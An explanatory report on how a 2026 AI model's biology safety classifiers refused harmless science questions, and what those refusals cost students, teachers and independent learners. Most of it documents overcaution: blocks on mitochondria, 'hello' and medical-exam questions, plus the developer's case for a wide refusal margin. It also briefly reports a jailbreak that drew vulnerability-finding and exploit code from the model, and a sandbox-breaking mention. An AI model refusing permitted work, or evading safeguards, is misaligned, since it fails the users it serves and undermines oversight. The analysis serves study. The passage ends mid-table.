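# Who pays when AI models refuse harmless science questions, and whether refusals push users to less safeguarded tools

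## How AI models come to refuse ordinary science questions

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on most subjects taught in school or university. The companies that build these models add safeguards to keep them from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons, but the safeguards also catch harmless questions. A false refusal is a harmless request that a model declines, blocks or hands to a weaker model. A pattern of false refusals in one model or on one subject is called over-refusal. Students, teachers, people studying on their own and working scientists all run into it. People disagree about who should bear the burden, and about whether refused users take their questions to models with weaker safeguards. Much of the argument in 2026 concerns Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic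 released in June and that would not explain mitochondria.

### Why developers guard biology and chemistry

A vaccine developer and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans. Someone who sees only a request for help with either step has little basis for judging whether the person asking means harm.

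Anthropic worries about people who disguise dangerous tasks as routine research. It cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which says several states probably maintain active offensive programmes in biological and chemical weapons.

For a long time Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. By June 2026 it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test it asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the way adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as carriers, assemble their outer shell. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, though Anthropic also noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

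Developers call the danger "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already find or do by other means. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". These are the company's assessments of its own product, and they are the whole basis for treating Fable differently from earlier models, so most of what follows depends on whether they are right.

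### How a refusal happens

Sometimes the model itself refuses. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

In other cases, a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system, screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats, files, web search results and material from connected apps. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

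When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the system by default sends it to a less capable Anthropic model. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may not help, because the original question is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get only a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model themselves.

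This makes complaints about Fable hard to interpret. A screenshot of a "refusal" may show a question that got no answer, or one that a different Claude model answered a moment later, and people who post screenshots rarely say which.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the most capable model it had made generally available. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, but it has different safeguards. These sent questions on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It put the rate at under 5% of sessions on average.

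That average, taken over all sessions, is useless for judging how often Fable blocked people who asked about biology. In August Anthropic confirmed that it had intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone who asked about cells would have been blocked nearly every time, while someone who used it to write code or tidy a spreadsheet might never have run into a biology block.

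Users found the blocks within about a day. Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, described a screenshot in which Fable refused "Tell me about mitochondria." Anthropic had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer such questions in Fable's place, so the block did not mean the company considered the material too dangerous to share.

According to Mint, Fable refused every query, even the word "hello", from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory. He suspected that his chat history, which was full of biology, was setting off the classifier. That is plausible given Anthropic's account of checks that read a model's memory, but Mint's report doesn't confirm it.

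Anthropic had also chosen to make Fable worse at advanced AI development, and some of the anger came from researchers who objected that it was doing so silently. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, spoke of "uniform disdain" for the new guardrail amid complaints about both biology and AI development. On biology, Anthropic replied that it had needed to be "overly conservative" at first and was working to remove needless obstructions.

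### The safety margin

Anthropic had decided in advance to block some requests that it believed to be harmless, and it has explained how. The mitochondria block may have resulted from that decision rather than from a bug, though some of the blocks probably were ordinary errors.

Anthropic ranks biology requests from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. Its classifier blocks dual-use and harmful requests, and also some that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes this margin for cybersecurity, explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable much larger than in any earlier launch.

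The margin exists because classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes miss dangerous ones (false negatives). Moving the boundary toward the harmless end produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. The margin also makes jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, less effective. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the boundary only a little, so when the margin is wide, the extra requests they get through are probably harmless anyway.

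A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Anthropic's own, shows why a developer might accept many false refusals. Suppose that answering a dangerous request does harm H, blocking a harmless one does harm C, and a given request has probability p of being dangerous. Blocking does less harm on average when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H). If H is a million times C, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Anthropic's stated reasoning is similar. It knew that the blocks would frustrate legitimate users and accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

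Even on these terms, a question about mitochondria should pass, because the answer would give a weapon-maker nothing that isn't in a school textbook. But the developer has only the classifier's estimate of p. A crude classifier cannot distinguish cell biology homework from pathogen engineering, so a cautious threshold blocks both. A more accurate classifier could let the homework through at no extra risk. Anthropic's account suggests that both caution and a crude classifier contributed to the over-refusal in June, though it is unclear how much each did. The company chose to launch with a very broad classifier and refine it later, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

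### Withdrawal and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Biology does not seem to have played any part in this. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government appeared to have learned of a jailbreak for finding software flaws. Anthropic later traced the matter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's tests found that less capable models could do the same. The government evidently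 took the bypass more seriously than Anthropic, which classed it as minor because it had reached only borderline material, the sort of case the margin is meant to absorb.

The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also confirmed the change. Anthropic brought the model back with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding. The company announced no change to the biology filters.

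Users noticed at once, and NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts from the first days of July in which Fable blocked or flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, mitochondria, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Unutmaz, who asked the cancer question, called the model "as useless as before". According to the notice users received, the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. The person who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with the flag, which is how a fallback appears to users.

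Users had posted the same mitochondria refusal in June, before the government stepped in, so the timing of the biology refusals does not fit some people's conclusion that Anthropic crippled Fable to get it back. The posts are otherwise weak evidence. People share the absurd cases and not the ordinary ones, so nobody can work out a refusal rate from them. They are believable mainly because Anthropic confirmed the policy that would produce such refusals.

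### The August rewrite

Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August 2026. According to its help page, the change took effect on 6 August on the company's own apps and platform, and would reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later.

The classifier learns from a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to specify in detail which benign uses to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. That wording allows for some misses, and outsiders have to take the result on trust.

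After the update, Fable was supposed to answer everyday health and educational questions far more often, such as those about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework. It was also supposed to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the update as "a rewrite, not a removal". Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

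The weaker model that answered blocked biology questions had also changed by then, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Opus 5 does not pass biology and chemistry questions to another model as Fable does, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. So a student whose question was blocked in August got an answer from a newer model than one whose question was blocked in June, whether or not the filter had changed.

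### What the 85% figure measures

Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The Next Web repeated the figure as a company claim, as did Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) when the next version of Fable came out on 1 September, but neither outlet measured it independently.

Anthropic's wording of the 85% reduction also changed. In August it applied to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September the company wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could be very different quantities. Suppose there were 100 biology fallbacks at launch, 80 on elementary or medical questions and 20 on research. Cutting all of them by 85% would leave 15. Cutting only the elementary and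 medical ones by 85% would leave 12, plus the 20 research fallbacks if those didn't change, for a total of 32. The narrower reading fits better with what Anthropic says it still blocks.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a case in which the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. A harmless question that falls into the safety margin counts as one, but a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus does not, because virology is inside the scope. The researcher has still met a false refusal in the ordinary sense, since her question was harmless and the model she chose did not answer it. Anthropic uses the same definition when it claims on its help page that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, so the claim can be true even if virologists' harmless questions are routinely blocked.

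### Changes since August

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the August biology safeguards. Life sciences research and development questions still went to the Opus models, while Anthropic prepared a program to give vetted professionals access to Mythos with looser safeguards.

The next real change came with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat app and two of its other products, and described the safeguards as equally robust. It is fairly clear that blocks have fallen since launch, but the size of the total drop can only be guessed. Combining the August and November figures would turn 100 blocks at launch into 15 in August and 9 in November. However, the two tests may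 not have covered the same products or the same mix of questions, and the August figure may apply only to elementary questions.

In November, most biology research tasks were still blocked and went to Opus 5 as before. Anthropic's tests from the same release give some idea of why. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report on an exercise in which expert teams worked through demanding scenarios with Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the testers found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached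 the company's next risk threshold for biology. Thezvi agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it.

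## What a false refusal costs the person who asked

Fable blocked far fewer biology questions in November 2026 than in June, but the number of blocks is a poor measure of the harm they did. A false refusal can delay one user by ten seconds and leave another without an answer, depending partly on what happens after the block and partly on where else the user can turn.

### What the user loses

Sometimes the user gets no answer at all. In the Claude apps, this happens when the user has turned off automatic switching or the weaker model also blocks the question. It is probably more common in products that other companies build on Claude. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on a model it recommends for that kind of refusal, but for some kinds it recommends none and the refusal stands. If a developer has set up no fallback, the programming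 interface returns what the software vendor Hyrax (2026) called "a successful-looking response that contained a refusal". If a tutoring app's developer overlooked this, a student could see a blank screen.

More often the user gets a weaker answer. At launch Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is hard to dispute for ordinary questions. In an anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions, the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for testing language models. Fable blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus answered all 120. The tester didn't report how many answers were right, but strong models had done well on MMLU for years,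 so a student who got Opus instead of Fable for one of these questions probably lost very little.

Researchers lose more. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the molecular biology hypotheses of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much better Mythos was, and the company made the comparison before Opus 5 became the fallback for biology. Anthropic also claims that Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. If so, falling back to a weaker model matters little for a homework question but quite a lot for a week of data analysis.

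One block can also affect later questions, because the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If someone asks ten questions in a row, each with a 10% chance of a block, and never switches back, the weaker model has a 1 − 0.9^k chance of answering question k, so it answers about four of the ten on average. If each block affected only its own question, the average would be one.

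Retrying takes time and sometimes money. Anthropic says on its help page that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. But the user has to guess which words caused the block, and editing won't help if the cause is a file or something in the model's memory. People can also lose their place in a long task. The Next Web reported that some sessions stopped partway through.

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for biology requests that its classifier blocked before Fable had written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If Opus then answers, that answer costs extra at Opus's rate. Fable's launch price was $10 per million input tokens (word fragments). At that price, a blocked short question sent on its own costs well under a cent, but a block late in a 100,000-token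 conversation could cost about a dollar, before any discount for text the system has already processed. Only people who pay by use would notice these charges.

A refused question might also count against the user's account. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If the company judged those cases correctly, they were not false refusals, but they give working biologists a reason to care how their questions look.

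Separately, Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for signs of harm right after it answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that users don't see these assessments and that the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. The system doesn't block anything itself, so a user can get a good answer and still be flagged. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 1%. If that means 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, a million of them would produce 10,000 mistaken flags. If it means 1% of flags are mistaken, the number is probably far smaller. A flag need not lead to anything worse, and losing an account over cell biology homework seems too unlikely to worry about much, though a virologist has more reason to be nervous.

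After two or three blocks, a user may decide that Fable is no good for biology and stop asking it about the subject. Developers can't count the questions that users never send, and the missing questions also distort the counts they do make. If annoyed biologists leave, the share of sessions with a block falls even though the classifier hasn't changed.

A refusal can also leave someone with a false idea of what is allowed. The anonymous tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which returned each block as an error message stating that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Taken literally, the message means that a question about natural selection in giraffes breaks the rules. The notice that users saw in July was gentler. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes a complaint by Unutmaz that Fable flagged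 the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Unutmaz knows that cancer is a legitimate subject, but someone new to biology may be less sure and might conclude that they had asked something shameful. How often this happens is unknown.

### Substitutes

How much a refusal matters depends on the user's alternatives. Someone with a knowledgeable colleague nearby can ask right away, while a student may have to wait until after the weekend to ask a teacher. A library is free but may take an evening. A second AI subscription is quick but costs money and may come with weaker safeguards.

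Each of these has a total cost s, made up of the time it takes, the money it takes and whatever the user loses because the answer is worse. Call the value of the original answer V. A sensible user picks the cheapest substitute, or gives up if every substitute costs more than the answer is worth. The cost of one refusal is therefore

c = min(V, s₁, s₂, s₃, …).

A user who is wrongly refused loses at most what the answer was worth, and loses little if there is even one good substitute. This assumes that the user knows what the substitutes are and can tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner often can't.

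The refusals that attract the most ridicule may be among the least harmful to the person who asked. Someone refused an explanation of mitochondria can find one in any biology textbook or get one from almost any other chatbot. The developer has a better excuse for refusing an obscure question about how a particular protein folds, but that refusal does more harm because few people can help with the question.

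Companies that test AI models had to decide how to count refusals when they scored Fable in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. One accepted the Opus answer whenever Fable fell back, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The first set fits a user who is happy with the fallback answer. The second fits someone whose app has no fallback, or who needs the stronger model and can't get it another way. Most users are somewhere between these two cases.

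### Adding up the cost for a group

For a group of users, the cost of false refusals is

cost = questions asked × false refusal rate × cost per refusal after substitutes.

Minutes are a convenient unit for what a person loses when an app refuses a harmless question. Suppose two groups of 200 people use the same app, which has no fallback. One group works in a large hospital laboratory. They ask a lot of questions, and when the app refuses one, they can get an answer from a colleague or another model in about two minutes. The other group is made up of adults studying biology alone. They ask a tenth as many questions and have nowhere else to take them, so a refused question goes unanswered. Assume each of them would gladly have spent half an hour to get the answer.

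| | Hospital laboratory | People studying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions per week | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| False refusal rate | 20% | 20% |
| False refusals per week | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cost per refusal | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total cost per week | about 67 hours | 100 hours |
| Cost per person | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |

The laboratory gets ten times as many refusals and would presumably send most of the complaints, but the people studying alone lose 50% more in total. A company that judged harm by counting refusals would wrongly prioritize the laboratory.

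Halving the refusal rate halves the time lost by both the laboratory and people studying alone. Suppose instead that the developer keeps the refusal rate the same but sends refused questions to a weaker model. People studying alone then lose only three minutes per refusal, mostly because the answer is slightly worse, and their total loss drops from 100 hours to 10. The laboratory's total hardly changes, because its staff already had a substitute that was just as good. The fallback helps most when people have no other substitute.

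The formula underestimates the cost when people stop asking. Suppose those studying alone get discouraged and ask only 500 questions a week. The formula then gives a cost of 50 hours, which looks like an improvement. But they have also lost the answers to 500 questions they would once have asked. If each answer was worth even ten minutes to them, that adds about 83 hours, and the true total rises to 133. The formula should use the number of questions people would ask if they expected an answer, but nobody knows that number.

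Counting lost minutes is also a crude measure, since it leaves out losses such as a student giving up on a course because of a few bad evenings.

### Why a low average can be misleading

The refusal rate in the formula must be the group's own, which developers rarely publish. Anthropic's launch average of under 5% of sessions, for example, combined cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers.

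Suppose that 5% of sessions concern biology and that 80% of those fall back. Biology then adds only 4 percentage points to the average fallback rate (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04), even though Fable blocks a biology student four times in five. If many programmers then sign up and the number of sessions on other subjects doubles, biology's contribution falls to about 2 points, but Fable still blocks the student just as often.

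The real numbers were probably close to this. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so biology can't have made up much more than 5% of early sessions. Otherwise, the average block rate would have been higher.

In the anonymous test, Fable's blocking varied widely by subject. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose to include, so it doesn't describe any particular user's experience.

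The tester emphasized that Fable blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions. With only 15 questions in each subject, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the classifier was stricter on school biology. It is much stronger evidence that the classifier blocked a high proportion of questions in both subjects. The tester also warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time, as it did in August.

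Professional testers found a similar pattern. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw Fable fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions, and that Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The anonymous tester had no blocks in computer security, probably because exam questions about security only ask for facts, while the cybersecurity classifier targets attempts to break into computer systems.

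The same person can also be blocked repeatedly. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, complained in June that Claude Code switched him from Fable to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session", even when he had typed only "hello!". According to Hyrax, this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of outside tools he had connected. One name contained "Global Burden of Disease". He couldn't inspect the classifier to confirm this, but his explanation fits Anthropic's statement that the checks cover everything the model reads. If he was right, his job gave him a false refusal rate close to 100% on every subject. Disconnecting the tools might have solved the problem, but he would have lost the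 use of them.

Famulare also described the switch as silent, although Anthropic had promised to inform users of every fallback. Someone who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer has no reason to look for a better one.

Anthropic expected the effects of another safeguard, which made Fable worse at advanced AI development, to be even more concentrated. Claburn reports that the company estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. The share would be lower if they sent more traffic than average, as AI developers may well do.

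Other published measurements leave out the classifier. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The company ran that evaluation on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. The result reflects the model's own behaviour, but requests to Fable 5.1 also had to pass the classifier.

The August update changed who was in the blocked minority. If the 85% cut had applied evenly, the share of questions blocked for the student in the illustration would have fallen from 80% to 12%, and biology's contribution to the average from 4 points to 0.6. But Anthropic kept blocking dual-use research, so a virologist's rate may hardly have changed. At 0.6 points, the problem would look nearly solved, but most of the remaining blocks would fall on people like her.

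## Students, teachers and independent learners

Learners faced the worst of Fable's over-refusal for only about forty days, not counting the June shutdown, because biology coursework was among the things Anthropic set out to unblock in August. Most people studying biology with a chatbot were using a different one at the time. How much the blocks affected the rest depends a good deal on whether they were students, teachers or people studying alone.

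### Students

Learning is one of the main things people use chatbots for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own data and classified about 10% of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching. ChatGPT was handling some 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so roughly 1.8 billion a week would have been about learning. The study excluded users under 18 and did not split tutoring by school subject, so the share that concerns biology is unknown.

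Two surveys show that many students use AI, but neither measured refusals. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 92% of full-time undergraduates used AI in some form, most often to have a concept explained. The Pew Research Center found in late 2024 that about a quarter of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, double the share a year earlier.

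For *How University Students Use Claude* (2025), Anthropic analysed several hundred thousand conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Computer science made up more than a third of them, compared with about 5% of American degrees, while the natural sciences and mathematics together made up about 15%. Few school pupils should be using Anthropic's own apps, because its terms have long required users to be 18. A pupil could still use a Claude model through a tutoring app, but Fable was Anthropic's most expensive generally available model, and a tutoring company had little reason to pay for it. So the school-level questions in the screenshots mostly came from adults.

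*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the refusals a biology or medical student would have run into. The researchers put eight sets of questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. One set was MedQA, 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exams. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of these, Opus 4.8 refused 0.4%, and GPT-5 answered them all.

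American medical students usually take Step 1 of the exam after their early years of basic science, and the later steps test how they would treat patients. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of Fable's refusals but only 45.1% of the questions it answered, which implies that Fable refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions (205 of 679) and about 3% of the others (17 of 594). A student learning how a receptor works would have been refused about ten times as often as one learning how to manage a patient. Similarly, Fable blocked every high-school biology question in the anonymous June test.

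Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable refused 222 MedQA questions and answered another 36 incorrectly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of these 258 questions correctly, so all three got at least 179 of the refused questions right.

Okonkwo and colleagues also found that none of their 1,945 refused requests, across all eight sets, went to Opus 4.8. They probably had not set up the fallback, though they present the result as conflicting with Anthropic's description of it. If so, their results show what a student would get from an app whose developers also hadn't set it up.

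If a student works through 40 Step 1 questions in an evening, Fable refuses about 12. In an app with no fallback, she has to look those up, but in the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers them. Opus got 95.0% of MedQA right, and Fable got 96.6% of the questions it answered, so the switch adds about 0.2 wrong answers over the evening (12 × 0.016), too few for her to notice.

The gap is wider on harder material. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist board questions, Fable refused 12.4% of the questions and answered 66.1% of the rest correctly, while Opus 4.8 answered 52.7% of the whole set correctly. Someone training as a specialist got less accurate help when Opus took over, though the comparison slightly overstates Fable's advantage if the refused questions were harder than average.

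Students could also use other companies' models. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested 52 models on 144 harmless biology prompts, some chosen because they are close to dangerous subjects. Almost every model answered almost every prompt, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. Most refusals involved the borderline prompts rather than plain biology. Fable as launched is very unlikely to have been among the 52, since it would have scored far below 75%.

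By contrast, three models in *RefusalBench* (2026) refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate biology research requests. The results may differ simply because the prompts do. A question about how cells divide is closer to SecureBio's harmless set than to a research request, so a student blocked by Fable could probably have got an answer elsewhere in a minute or two.

### Teachers

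*Teaching for Tomorrow*, a 2025 report by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, found that 60% of American public school teachers had used an AI tool for their work during the previous school year. For *How Educators Use Claude* (2025), Anthropic examined about 74,000 conversations from university staff, and more than half were about developing teaching materials.

No published study seems to have measured how often models refuse teachers, or what teachers do after a refusal. The education reports from AI companies describe the conversations that took place, so they contain little about blocked requests. The tests of Fable used exam questions, which students answer but which are only part of what teachers ask for.

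A classifier is probably more likely to flag some teachers' requests than students' requests, though this is a guess. A student asks what a plasmid is, while a teacher planning a practical class asks how to get bacteria to take one up, at what temperature, and how to dispose of the plates. This is a standard school experiment, but the teacher's questions resemble a request for a laboratory protocol. The August rewrite covered educational questions, but it is unclear how it treated requests like this one.

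Teachers, however, have better substitutes than almost anyone. They know the subject, can recognise a poor answer, and have textbooks, colleagues and last year's worksheets. A refusal probably adds a few minutes to their preparation, and it would affect a class only if the teacher gave up on the lesson as a result. Thirty pupils who miss a good 20-minute demonstration lose ten pupil-hours, far more than the teacher loses, but an AI refusal is unlikely to make a teacher cancel one.

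Teachers who want fewer blocked requests have few formal options. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards and counts supervised education as an approved use, but a university laboratory course fits that category more easily than a school does.

### People learning on their own

Independent learners are the hardest group to count. The 10% of ChatGPT messages that are about tutoring and teaching include theirs, but the figure doesn't separate them from messages by enrolled students. Independent learners have no teacher to ask and often no classmates, so by the cost formula they lose the most per refusal.

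Some people, such as the parent of an undiagnosed child, are learning because they have to. That parent might well type the kind of question found in RareBench, one of the sets that Okonkwo and colleagues used, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and the other three models refused none. It blocked almost all the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders that children are born with, such as phenylketonuria. The few cases it answered were nearly all autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. Nobody has explained why the classifier treated these diseases differently, and it was inconsistent even within one disease, as Fable answered two Marfan syndrome cases and refused a third.

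In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 would have answered these. It named the right disease first in 27.4% of cases and somewhere in its list of ten in 56.8%. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused prompts, Fable answered 104 of them and put the right disease first in 39.4% of those. Those 104 may have been easy cases, so this doesn't establish that Fable was better at diagnosis. If it was, a person could lose something important through the switch without any way of knowing, unlike with mitochondria.

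People learning on their own are also less able to judge the alternatives. In one of the July posts that NDTV Profit collected, an account called HealthRanger used the complaints about Fable to advertise its own free AI engine for questions about cancer research, vaccines and "natural cures". A medical student would probably be suspicious of that combination, but someone new to the subject might be glad to get any answer.

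### Who had Fable to begin with

Poorer users probably lose less than others from Fable's over-refusal, even though they have fewer alternatives, because Anthropic has never offered a Fable model on its free plan. According to Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, free users got the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models, while paying subscribers also got Opus.

Terms for subscribers kept changing. At launch, Pro, Max and Team plans included Fable until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The export-control order cut that short. When the model came back in July, Anthropic extended the included access several times. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that from 20 July, Max subscribers could use Fable within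 limits, while Pro subscribers paid for what they used after a one-time $100 credit. Notebookcheck found that there was no such credit for Fable 5.1 in September. Max costs $100 or $200 a month (Willison, 2026), and Pro costs $20.

| Period in 2026 | Free | Pro, $20 a month | Max, $100 or $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No Fable | Included | Included |
| 12 to 30 June | No Fable | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
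| July, before the 20th | No Fable | Included at first, with extensions | Included, with extensions |
| From 20 July | No Fable | Pay per use, $100 credit | Included, up to half the plan's limit |
| Fable 5.1, from 1 September | No Fable | Pay per use, no new credit | Included, up to half the plan's limit |

The strictest blocks therefore affected paying users. A student on the free plan could ask Sonnet about mitochondria throughout June and July. She never had the stronger model, but that probably matters little for ordinary coursework. Even Opus 4.6, the oldest Claude model that Okonkwo and colleagues tested, answered 94.3% of MedQA questions correctly. They didn't test Haiku or Sonnet, so the disadvantage to free users remains unmeasured.

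The timing was worst for subscribers on the $20 Pro plan. Their plan included Fable while the biology filter was at its broadest, but by the time Anthropic fixed the filter in August, they were paying for each question with credits. If the credits run at the launch price for developers, a question of 200 tokens with an answer of 1,000 costs only about five cents, so $100 buys nearly 2,000 of them. Still, a student who already pays $20 and can use Opus at no extra charge has little reason to spend more on a model that refused her questions in July.

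Income does matter among subscribers. Someone who can afford two or three AI subscriptions loses a minute when one of them blocks a question, while someone who saved up for one has to fall back on free tools. Free users may eventually face the same blocks. Free models tend to gain the abilities of today's most expensive model within a year or two, and if Anthropic is worried about what a model can do, it could add the same kind of filter to them. But Opus 5 answers biology questions without handing them on, which suggests the company won't add such filters automatically.

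### Whether models refuse some people more than others

In the cases so far, who was blocked depended on the plan and the subject of the question. There is some evidence, most of it old, that models have also reacted to the person asking.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used 1,000 school science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Before each multiple-choice question they placed a short biography of an invented user, varying the person's education, English and country. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and liked fishing. As a control, they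 also asked every question without a biography. They counted a refusal whenever the model did not pick an answer.

| Share of questions refused | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
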